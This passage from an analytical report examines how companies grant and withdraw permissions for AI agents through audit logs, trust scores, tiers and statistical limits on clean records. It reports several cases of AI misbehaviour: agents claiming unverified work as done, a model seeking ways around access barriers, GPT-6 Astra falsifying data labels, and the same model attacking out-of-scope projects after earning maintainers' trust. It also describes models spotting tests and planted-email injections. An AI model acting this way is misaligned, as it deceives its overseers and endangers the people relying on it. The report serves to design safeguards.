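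The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose the invoice agent may send payments unattended because a separate service screens them for fraud. If that service fails, the agent is as reliable as before, but part of the reason for the permission is gone, so payments should wait for a person to review them. Shajari lists a failed security control as one reason to withdraw authority, though none of the reported tests includes one. Zhang and Zhang would stop an agent whose sandbox, logging or approval rules had weakened.

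The tests show that the program follows its map correctly, but not that it would detect a real change, because Shajari supplied both the changes and the map. If a dependency is missing from the map, a change to it triggers nothing. Shajari acknowledges that an attacker could also fake signs of trouble to keep an agent from working. Shajari designed both the system and its tests, and has patent applications pending in the area.

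### Strict rules, loose rules and what to keep

A rule that treats every updated agent as a new one can stop an agent from ever earning a useful record. Suppose a company wants 500 correct payments before it lets an agent pay unattended, and the agent prepares 20 each working day. It needs 25 working days, or five weeks. If the model provider releases an update every month and each update resets the count, the agent never qualifies. Developers would also have a reason to postpone security fixes, since every fix would erase the agent's record.

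If a person must approve each change instead, approval fatigue returns. Qin and colleagues warn that sign-off becomes a formality when it is required too often, and they suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits agreed beforehand.

Their own design for robots that keep learning identifies a robot by the hash of a signed document rather than by any of its parts. The document sets out the robot's purpose, prohibitions, authority and permitted bodies. The robot may learn freely without changing the hash, but wider authority or a new model supplier needs the operator's signature. This keeps it clear who authorised what, but it does not make the robot's past behaviour good evidence of how it will behave now.

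The design also relies on software that can determine what each action will do. In Qin and colleagues' tests with 32 disguised attacks, a monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75% through, while one that traced their effects let none through. They caution that such tracing works for a restricted set of actions but remains an unsolved problem for open-ended ones.

A loose rule has the opposite problem. An agent keeps the permissions it earned with one model even after a different model replaces it, and a provider could substitute a cheaper model without the customer noticing. Someone who bought or stole an agent with a good record could also exploit its reputation.

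Shajari describes three ways a company can respond when an agent changes through its own learning. The company can restrict the agent to a sandbox or supervised work until it passes new tests, let it keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or let it keep them all if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change. The second option seems the best default, for upgrades as well as learning, because it avoids a full reset without assuming that nothing important has changed.

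Permissions that outside software enforces can also usually survive a model upgrade. If the accounting system limits the invoice agent to reading one table, a new model cannot use that permission to change the table. But choosing which supplier to pay depends on the model's judgment, so the agent should not regain that right until there is fresh evidence about the new model.

To apply such a rule, the company has to know which version of the agent took each action, so each entry in the audit log should record the model, prompt, tools, harness and memory state. If a provider will not disclose when it changes a model, the company can record only the model's name and the date, and should give older entries less weight.

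## Widening permissions from recorded behaviour

Once each log entry identifies the version of the agent that acted, a company can use a trust model, which sets an agent's permissions by applying rules to its history. A rule might let the invoice agent pay small bills unattended after enough correct payments, then withdraw that right after a bad one. The rule can be no more reliable than the log, so the company first has to decide what its systems will record.

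### What the enforcing systems must record

Silverlock's Agent Access Model takes its activity log from the components that issue credentials, check tool calls, narrow permissions and control network traffic. If the invoice agent tried to pay a false account number, the entry might contain these values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and template | Run 58, monthly supplier payments |
| Principal and agent | The clerk; the invoice agent |
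| Enforcing component | The harness |
| Operation and resource | Create a payment; bank transfers |
| Scope requested | £600 to account 9902 |
| Decision | Refused |
| Version of the task's permissions | 3 |
| Outcome | No money sent |

The log has to include refused actions. If it listed only completed payments, an agent that tried ten forbidden transfers would look the same as one that tried none. The log also has to distinguish reading records from modifying them, because the two pose different risks.

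Silverlock lets the agent's own reports supplement the log but never replace it, because a planted email that redirects a payment can also change how the agent describes that payment afterwards.

An agent's account of its work can be unreliable even without an attacker. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 working sessions with coding agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, 186 of them (57.8%) with no test or other verification in between. Unverified work may still be correct, so 57.8% isn't an error rate. But a trust model that counted all 322 items as successes would be relying on the agents' unverified claims for most of them.

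The sessions also contained 3,548 requests to change files, of which 40 never succeeded. A log that records only the start of each operation would show those 40 changes as if they had been made. Each log entry therefore needs to include both the request and its result.

Log entries can be missing or not match the actual decisions if developers write the logging code separately from the code that makes the decisions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao avoid this in AgentCap by building each decision and its record in the same branch of the program, from the same values.

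Khan and K S protect the record against later changes. Each entry in their log contains a hash calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so altering one entry breaks all the hashes that follow. Somebody who controlled the entire log could still recalculate the hashes undetected unless the company kept a copy of the latest one elsewhere.

Keeping full transcripts would also risk storing passwords and keys. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or keys in 1,326 raw records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Their log leaves out message text and file contents, and is a fifth the size of the raw transcripts. Silverlock likewise argues that a useful log does not need every prompt and response.

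Even a complete log doesn't show whether an agent's actions were correct, which matters for trust. The harness can record that the bank accepted a payment, but not whether the company owed the money. That information comes later, from a clerk's correction or a supplier's complaint. AgentCap relies on the surrounding software to label a completed call as anomalous, and the other trust models also need a source of such labels.

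### How people already widen permissions

Most people who give an agent more freedom today do so without consulting a log. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

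Growing trust is one of several possible explanations. Claude Code at the time asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have just discovered a setting they would have preferred from the start. More experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The auto-approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

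Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than readers might infer from the 9%. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also can't undo an irreversible action that the agent has already taken.

According to Anthropic's August post, by the summer 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share of users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

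Such choices widen many permissions at once, and the permissions don't automatically narrow after a mistake. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that most of the commercial agents it reviewed give users continuing control, but few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems it surveyed let users edit or revoke a permission already granted.

Some researchers have tried to learn directly from users' decisions. Hedwig, a system described in *Let the Agent Do It?*, uses developers' past decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts which data a user would let an agent see. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, and its predictions for users with no history were right 66.9% of the time.

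That study also found that people grant an agent fewer permissions after it makes mistakes, so their choices partly reflect its performance. But a system that predicts approval will also learn any habit users have of clicking "allow".

### A score that falls quickly and recovers slowly

AgentCap's trust model works from outcomes instead. Each agent has a score t between 0 and 1, which changes after every outcome:

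good outcome: t becomes t + r(1 − t)

bad outcome: t becomes t(1 − d)

By default, t starts at 0.8, r is 0.01 and d is 0.3. A good outcome therefore closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1, while a bad one removes 30% of the score. Under the sample banking policy, three bad outcomes in a row have these effects:

| Event | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | 0.8 | It may send payments |
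| First bad outcome | 0.56 | It can no longer get a payment token |
| Second bad outcome | 0.392 | It loses all permissions to write |
| Third bad outcome | 0.274 | It loses every permission and enters the sandbox |

Recovery from a single bad outcome is slow. At 0.56, the score is 0.44 below the maximum, and payments require it to be within 0.20. Each good outcome multiplies the distance by 0.99, so the agent needs the smallest n for which

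0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20

The answer is 79. An agent with one bad outcome in every hundred, evenly spaced, would eventually spend about 70% of its time below the payment threshold.

The formula gives all good outcomes the same weight, and does the same for bad ones, so seventy-nine balance checks would restore the right to send money. Since AgentCap counts its own refusals as bad outcomes, an agent that proposed a payment without first checking the balance would be penalised as much as one that tried to pay a thief.

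This score works better for withdrawing permissions than for widening them. A new agent starts at 0.8, exactly the score the sample policy requires for payments. A company could make agents earn this permission by raising the threshold to 0.9, and a new agent would then need 69 good outcomes in a row to qualify.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of starting score, rates and thresholds. Agents entered the sandbox after 1 to 10 bad outcomes, and the one legitimate request in each trial went through every time. Because each trial had only one such request, the test gives little evidence of how often an honest agent would lose permissions over months of work.

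Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, also count failures more heavily than successes, but their score gradually forgets old evidence. If an agent succeeds with probability ρ and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, the score settles at

T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

If each failure counts three times as much as a success, the trust score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. A score of 0.8 would require a success rate of about 92.3%. Under AgentCap's default formula, the same average score requires about 99.2%. Because the same score can reflect different success rates, a company cannot safely copy a threshold from one system to another.

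The system proposed by Nipu and colleagues keeps five such scores for each agent, including one for how reliable the agent's statements are and one for how cooperatively it behaves. The system recalculates permissions at every step, and a low reliability score pulls down the others. An agent that stays cooperative while its statements become less reliable would therefore lose access. The method requires an informative test for each score, and the paper assumes that such tests are available.

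### Tiers and the effect of history

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a system that scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and groups the scores into tiers. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

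| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter from below | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with review only afterwards |

To be promoted, an agent must stay above the entry score for the whole 50-action window. It is demoted when its score falls to the bottom of the tier's range, five points below the entry score. An agent with a score of 73 may therefore be in either of two tiers. If it is climbing from 65, it is still supervised, and a person approves its riskier actions. If it has slipped from 80, it is still trusted and can act without prior approval.

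The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching tiers with every small change in its score. It also means that two agents with the same score can be in different tiers. That inconsistency seems acceptable, but anyone reading the log needs the agent's tier as well as its score.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that scores 95 on everything except safety, where it scores 50, still has a total of 86, well inside the trusted tier. AWS therefore gives safety a separate minimum, and an agent that falls below it moves to a lower tier at once. A detected prompt injection has the same effect. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

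Software outside the agent enforces the tier. While an agent is on probation, a policy forbids it from using any tool that writes, executes or deletes, and the gateway leaves those tools out of the list the agent sees. Promotion removes that policy. When one agent delegates to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies, so a supervised agent gains no permissions by delegating to an autonomous one.

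AWS describes a pattern that customers can build and reports no test of it. A simulation of another design, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), gives some idea of how such rules behave. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, combine three measurements between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

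Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. TRAP then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last measurement, the agent drops at once to the level its new score supports, unless it is already at or below that level.
2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level three times in a row, the agent rises one level.
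3. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

For example, an agent at level 3 needs three consecutive scores of 0.70 or more to reach level 4. No agent can be promoted to the top level, because that requires a score of 0.85 and these weights give at most 0.80, even with perfect trust and stability and zero risk.

Shihab and colleagues generated 100 synthetic histories in which an agent's condition collapsed and later recovered. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that needs three consecutive measurements before raising or lowering an agent's authority. TRAP cut the agent's authority in the same interval as the collapse, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. Once conditions began to improve, TRAP granted its first promotion after 10.7 intervals on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. TRAP granted 55.5% of its promotions while the trust component was still below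 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

A slow decline gets past the first rule. If readiness falls from 0.72 to 0.63, 0.54 and then 0.45, no single drop exceeds 0.10. The agent keeps level 4, although its score now supports only level 2. The researchers spread the same deterioration over longer periods and counted how many of 20 intervals the agent spent with more authority than its score supported:

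| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| One interval | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

TRAP lowered the agent's level in only 4 of the 300 runs with a gradual decline. Shihab and colleagues suggest but have not tested a second trigger based on the score itself. AWS's demotion at the bottom of a tier has a trigger of that kind.

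As with AWS's tiers, an agent's history can matter as much as its current state. In one example, two agents both had a readiness score of 0.536, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3. If their scores didn't change, the first agent would rise to level 2 and stop, because moving up from level 2 requires 0.55. The second would stay at level 3 indefinitely.

### Promoting an agent, a skill or a task

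AgentCap, AWS and TRAP each give one score or level to a whole agent. An invoice agent that is excellent at matching orders and poor at drafting emails would get the same standing for both. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, instead promote one skill at a time:

| Stage | What the agent may do with the skill | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch, without producing anything | Works as usual |
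| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every one |
| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves it before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill | Handles exceptions |

A person alone decides when the agent may move from observing to the sandbox. For each later promotion, the system divides the agent's work into consecutive batches and calculates the share of each that a person had to correct. The latest share must be below a fixed limit and lower than the share three batches earlier. If the company has a validated way to score quality, enough of the latest batch must also reach an acceptable score. A person must then authorise the promotion.

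Suppose an agent matches invoices in batches of 20, and a person corrects 6 matches in the first batch, then 4, 3 and 1 in the next three. The correction rate has fallen from 30% to 5%. If the limit is 10%, a person can now consider widening the agent's permissions.

Taken literally, the first criterion excludes an agent that needed no corrections in its first batch, because no later batch can have a lower correction rate. A company would presumably make an exception for agents already well below the limit.

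Weber and Taneja point to a more serious weakness, which is that the correction rate also falls when the reviewer stops reading carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer and occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

The system demotes a skill without needing approval when its correction rate exceeds another limit, or when the work looks too different from what the agent has done before. The agent must then qualify again and get a new authorisation.

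Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, also attach trust to skills. They store each skill's trust level in the same versioned files as the company's instructions for that skill. Agents may revise the instructions, but the system rejects any model's attempt to edit the trust level. Without that restriction, an agent improving its own instructions could raise its trust level in the same edit.

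Widening permissions separately for each skill makes the evidence more relevant to each permission, but the evidence accumulates more slowly. An agent that completes 100 jobs a week across ten skills produces only about ten new results for each. The boundaries between skills are also unclear. Paying a familiar supplier and paying a new one could count as one skill or two, and that choice determines whether a record of paying familiar suppliers counts towards permission to pay new ones.

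Cloudflare's grant review changes the template for a kind of task, not the standing of an agent or a skill. The Grant Review Loop compares each template with the log of runs. If a permission has gone unused across many successful runs, the loop proposes removing it. If the system keeps refusing an action and the work keeps failing as a result, the loop may propose adding the permission, provided the task's definition and the owner of the data support the change.

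The nightly reconciliation agent is a good candidate for wider permissions because it loses access to vendor support before it has compared the figures. If the log recorded refused support requests on every night with a genuine exception, the policy's owner could approve a narrow support operation for later runs.

Silverlock warns against acting on the counts alone. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission unused for months may be there for a rare emergency. Each proposal and its evidence therefore go to a person.

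This evidence shows something different from AgentCap's score. Repeated refusals can show that a job needs a permission, while a record of good outcomes is meant to show that an agent will use it well. A reliable agent may not need to send payments, and an agent that can't do its job without sending them may be unreliable. A company should ask for both kinds of evidence before it widens permissions, but most of these designs collect only one.

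### Automatic promotion or a person's approval

The designs also differ in who makes the change and in how far anybody has tested them:

| Design | What gains permissions | Who widens them | Who narrows them | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | An agent | Software | Software | Benchmarks with real models; a separate sweep of the trust settings |
| AWS's tiers | An agent | Software | Software | None reported |
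| TRAP | An agent | Software | Software | Synthetic histories, no agent |
| Trust-Gated Capability Control | An agent | Software | Software | Numerical simulation, no agent |
| The Digital Apprentice | A skill | A person, once the criteria are met | Software | A small test of output quality |
| The Agentic Company OS | A skill | A person | Software | None reported |
| Progressive Trust | An agent | A person | A person, or software in mild cases | None reported |
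| Grant review | A task template | A person | A person | None reported |

Two of these involved real models. AgentCap's benchmark results do not separate the effect of the trust score from that of the system's other checks. The Digital Apprentice test used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge. Written guidance drawn from an expert's methods raised average quality from 0.717 to 0.957, but the test did not promote any skill. None of the eight works reports a trial in which a live agent earned a wider permission and researchers then measured how the agent used it.

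The choice between software and a person therefore rests on argument. Software applies the same rule every time and can handle thousands of agents. People are slower, and many approve almost everything they see. But promotions are much rarer than tool calls, so a person who decides only on promotions should have more time for each one. A wrongful promotion can also do more harm than a wrongful demotion, since it may lead to a payment that nobody can recover, while a demotion usually delays some work.

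*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), an internet standards proposal by a single author, has the firmest rule. Software may recommend a promotion but never apply one, and operators cannot switch this rule off. A recommendation requires at least 20 sessions of evidence on each of five measures, none of them declining, and no strongly negative event in the past 30 days. The scores come only from records signed by the enforcing system.

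Those scores also decay towards 0.5, the starting score for a new agent, when the agent is idle. Under the default settings, a score of 0.88 for asking for help at the right moments would drop to 0.69, halfway back to the start, after 45 days without new evidence. The draft is inconsistent about scores below 0.5, because one rule forbids any increase without new evidence while another lets them drift up towards 0.5.

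The score for asking for help also depends on how carefully people respond. Under the draft, an agent's score rises if the person approves, redirects or stops the action, but falls if the person approves within 30 seconds, because the draft classes such questions as trivial. A tired reviewer who clicks "allow" without reading the request would therefore lower the score of an agent that was right to ask.

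Most of the designs let software reduce permissions without waiting for a person, which makes sense when an agent is causing harm. Sato allows this only for the mildest of three classes of warning. A person must approve the reduction for the two more urgent classes, so the agent could keep its permissions longest when the evidence against it is worst. Requiring approval only for the mildest class would be safer.

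Automatic demotion also lets an attacker stop an agent from working, and Shajari's design has the same risk. Under AgentCap's defaults, instructions planted in three emails could cause three refused calls in a row and put a new agent in the sandbox. So even if software imposes a demotion, a person should be able to review it soon afterwards.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest granting permissions according to the stakes. An agent whose reputation exceeds a threshold could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, and would lose them if its record got worse. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, permissions would depend on the risk of the particular action.

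Sato's draft contains a similar compromise. A person sets a limit on what the agent may do, and only a person can raise it. Within that limit, a policy can use the agent's scores to grant or remove access automatically. For the invoice agent, the finance manager might set a limit of £1,000 per payment. Software could let the agent start at £50 and move towards £1,000 as its record grew, but a payment of £1,001 would still need the manager's approval.

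## What a good record does and does not prove

Suppose the invoice agent has made 500 payments of up to £50 with no known error, and the finance manager is thinking of letting it pay up to £1,000 at a time. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The record is complete, so an error would appear in it.
2. The agent that makes the next payments is the same one that made the last 500.
3. The new payments resemble the old ones.
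4. The agent behaves the same way when more money is at stake or nobody is checking.
5. The company can afford a failure at the new limit.

Even if all five are true, 500 payments may be too few.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails each action with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

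(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After an agent has made 500 payments without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. After 3,000, it could still be as high as 0.1%, and at that rate an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would fail about ten times daily.

The same method works for records that include failures:

| Record | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
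|---|---|---|
| 10 successes in 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 9 in 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 90 in 100 | 10% | 16% |
| 500 in 500 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 in 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

An agent that succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and one that succeeded in 90 of 100 have the same observed success rate, but the first agent's true failure rate might be more than a third. If a company lets agents draft supplier emails once it is confident that they fail less than 20% of the time, only the second agent qualifies, and neither is close to qualifying to make payments unattended.

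Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this calculation to set promotion thresholds in a product they sell. To be 95% confident that an agent fails at most 5% of the time, they require 59 clean approvals in a row. A limit of 2% requires 149, and 0.5% requires 598. A rejection resets the count to zero, so by their calculation, an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row.

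Taneja and Weber present the 392 trials as a burden, but the number also points to a weakness in the rule. With unlimited attempts, an agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually succeed 59 times in a row. The 95% confidence applies to a single run of 59 trials, not to the best run in a long history. A company should fix the number of trials in advance or use a method that counts earlier failures, an option Taneja and Weber mention.

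### Dependent trials and rare harms

The formula treats each payment as an independent trial. If the 500 payments went to only 25 suppliers, and the agent handles every invoice from a given supplier in the same way, the record contains only 25 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 11%.

Failures can also share a hidden cause. Suppose a harmful outcome requires two steps, each with a 1% chance of success. If the steps are independent, both succeed once in 10,000 attempts. But *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one hidden condition decides both steps, they succeed or fail together. The harm then occurs once in 100 attempts, even though each step's success rate is unchanged.

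Their main result concerns tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record is enough for up to 169 attempts in deployment, but only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed. An agent that saves its progress between runs can therefore be much riskier than its test results suggest.

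Rare, severe harms are the hardest to rule out. An agent that sends a ruinous payment once in every 10,000 has a 74% chance of making 3,000 payments without a ruinous one. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 payments with no ruinous ones. At 20 payments each working day, that would take roughly six years, and the company would probably have replaced the model long before then.

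Large tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour and none for the most severe kind, where an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the most severe kind could still occur in one of every 18,000 tasks.

A single failure can be far more informative than a clean record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the two using a benchmark of 520 trials. Suppose an agent causes a certain harm either once in 100,000 actions or once in 200,000. Completing all 520 trials without the harm raises the odds of the safer rate by only about 0.3%, while one harm in the 520 nearly doubles the odds of the more dangerous rate. This difference supports rules that withdraw permissions faster than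 they grant them.

### Whether the record fits the next task

**The record may be incomplete.** Some errors stay hidden for months, until a supplier complains or an auditor finds them. If the company discovers only half of its agent's failures, 500 apparently clean payments are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2%. Zhang and Zhang also note that test results and task histories often come from the same session that would gain wider permissions. The company can reduce both problems by using logs from the systems that enforce the agent's permissions, counting a payment only after the dispute period has passed, and checking a random sample against the original invoices. The sample also lets the company estimate how many errors it normally misses.

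Relying on a good record assumes that the same agent will act next, but a new model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. OpenAI tested how models respond to a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. This was an improvement, but the older model's record would still have been a poor guide to the newer one. Under the continuity rules described earlier, a company that changes models can keep the part of the record that still applies and retest what the rest covered.

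A good record is evidence of how an agent will handle new tasks only if they resemble past ones. An agent can build a good record on easy work, such as paying familiar suppliers. Raising its payment limit also changes the work, because a £1,000 payment is a more attractive target for fraud than a £50 one. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent may be able to do a job without knowing enough to judge whether other agents can do it, so a record of doing the work does not justify permission to delegate it.

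Small differences between tasks can matter too. In a simulated research task that Apollo Research ran for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs. From the clean runs alone, an evaluator would have put the upper bound on the falsification rate at 0.015%, but the rate without the explanation was 0.17%, more than eleven times as high.

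New cases always differ in some way from old ones, so we could learn nothing from past evidence if we required identical tasks. It is more practical to change one thing at a time. The manager could first raise the limit to £100 for the same suppliers, and treat new suppliers as a separate permission with its own record.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

An agent may behave well only while it is being watched or has little to gain from misbehaving. According to recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, models often recognise when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported this of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI found it with GPT-6 Astra.

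Ordinary work under review has a related problem. Taneja and Weber point out that their approval counts describe an agent with a human reviewer, while promotion removes the reviewer. They even say that a clean run is evidence about the reviewer and not the agent. That seems too strong, since a rejection resets the count and so registers as a failure. But the count can't show how the agent would act if it knew nobody would review its work.

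An agent can also behave well to gain trust that it plans to exploit later. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cyber security challenges in a simulated environment, and in some runs the model attacked open-source projects outside the scope of the challenge. Its methods included making legitimate contributions to a project so that the developers would trust it and later accept malicious code. A maintainer who judged the model by those early contributions would have seen a clean record. The institute recorded attacks on out-of-scope projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. OpenAI's system card doesn't report how many of those runs involved building trust first.

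The person or company behind an agent may have a similar incentive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a market in which a better reputation brings an agent more business, and so more money that it could steal. Leaving aside the cost of good service and any future earnings, cheating once pays at least as well as honest work when

(θ − f) × v ≥ R

Here v is the value entrusted to the agent, θ is the share it could take, f is its fee as a share of v, and R is the cost of starting again under a new identity. Suppose the agent could take half the money, earns a 2% fee and would need £4,800 to start again. Cheating becomes attractive above £10,000, because (0.50 − 0.02) × £10,000 = £4,800. A trust model that rewards good behaviour by raising the agent's limit from £1,000 to £20,000 would therefore make cheating attractive.

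The operator may still stay honest to protect future earnings, since cheating destroys a valuable reputation. This incentive works best when starting again is slow and expensive. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish a persistent, accountable identity from an account that its owner can easily abandon. A deposit forfeited after misconduct also makes cheating less profitable, but it ties up an honest operator's money.

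A good reputation can also weaken people's response to failure. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models agents that may falsely report high confidence to win work. In the model, the more a user trusts an agent, the more readily they attribute its failure to bad luck. A fixed rule for demoting agents avoids that error, provided someone labels the failures correctly.

The best remedy is to collect evidence under the conditions that will apply after promotion. The company could let the agent make small payments without prior review, then audit a random sample that the agent cannot predict. If 300 audited payments contain no errors, the error rate for unreviewed payments of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. However, auditing £50 payments cannot reveal an agent that is waiting to misbehave on a £50,000 payment, so only a limit on the amount protects against that.

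### What a failure would cost

An acceptable failure rate depends on what each failure costs. The invoice agent makes 20 payments each working day, or about 400 a month, so a failure rate of 0.6% would mean about 2.4 wrong payments a month. If each payment is limited to £1,000, the expected loss is at most £2,400 a month. With the same record and a limit of £10,000, it could be as much as £24,000.

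A monthly average can be misleading if failures happen together. One poisoned note in the agent's memory could redirect every payment on the same day, which could cost the company up to £20,000 even with a £1,000 limit on each payment. The company therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well. It should also expect failures to accumulate. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions.

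Some failures are unacceptable however rare they are. Taneja and Weber divide actions into 33 types and never let an agent earn permission to take 13 of them unattended, including deploying software, reading credentials and deleting repositories. They reason that a clean record cannot make an irreversible action reversible. But people must then approve those actions indefinitely, and may stop reading the requests. A company can sometimes avoid the need for approval by making the action reversible, for example by holding large payments for a day before the bank releases them.

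### Whether performance can raise the limit

Many companies would find it natural to let an agent earn more authority as a new employee does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) makes the comparison explicit by using job titles for its four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main requirements for promotion to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Observe and report | None (starting level) |
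| Junior | Recommend actions that a person approves | Two weeks as an intern |
| Senior | Act, then notify people | Four weeks as a junior, over 95% accuracy, penetration testing |
| Principal | Act autonomously within a domain | Eight weeks as a senior, over 99% accuracy, adversarial testing |

Every promotion also requires a record without critical incidents, evidence of business value and approval from named people. A significant incident at the top level triggers automatic demotion. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, still built on this ladder in June, in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

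Such a ladder is useful because nobody knows beforehand how much authority an agent can handle. A limit set on the first day will probably be too high for an untested agent or too low for one that has worked well for a year. With a ladder, early mistakes do less damage, and people have a reason to keep measuring. The alliance describes a healthcare IT team that began with a read-only agent after a near miss with an over-privileged automated workflow. Staff later approved more than 95% of the agent's recommendations without changes. The alliance doesn't name the organisation or say how many recommendations that figure is based on.

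The ladder's time limits are weaker than they look because they count weeks, not actions. The invoice agent would make 800 payments in eight weeks, and a clean record would not rule out a critical incident rate of up to about 0.4%. An agent that acts once a day could qualify for the top level after 40 actions, which would not rule out a rate of up to about 7%.

The comparison with employees is also weakest where companies rely on it most. Shajari argues that agents don't inherently have professional responsibility or respond to career incentives and penalties as people do. An employee who steals may lose their job, professional licence and freedom. Ending an agent's run is not a comparable punishment, although its operator can still face consequences. Companies can also copy an agent a hundred times, and every copy may have the same fault, so one deceptive email could fool them all, which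 rarely happens with a hundred employees.

Good performance doesn't usually remove every limit, even for people. Many companies require two signatures on a large payment no matter how long the employee has worked there. This is closer to the position of Zhang and Zhang, who accept that an agent may earn permissions below a limit but argue that its performance must never raise the limit. Skill at matching invoices, for example, does not show that an agent will resist planted instructions.

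Suppose software raises an invoice agent's limit from £50 to £500, then £5,000, then £50,000, each time after enough correct payments. In the worst case, an attacker controls the agent and has it make correct payments until it reaches the highest limit. If the agent can produce all the evidence for promotion through its own work, the company is protected only against payments above £50,000, even while the current limit is £50. A £1,000 ceiling that no evidence can raise keeps every payment at or below £1,000, even if the whole record is false.

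Promotion below the ceiling is still useful because it keeps an unreliable agent from causing avoidable losses. The evidence for promotion doesn't have to be secure against an attacker, because the ceiling limits the damage if the evidence is wrong. To guarantee a limit lower than the ceiling, the company must make promotion depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as an independent audit or a manager's signature. Zhang and Zhang also recommend that unused permissions lapse, since otherwise an agent tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. This doesn't improve the worst case, because the agent can earn the permissions again.

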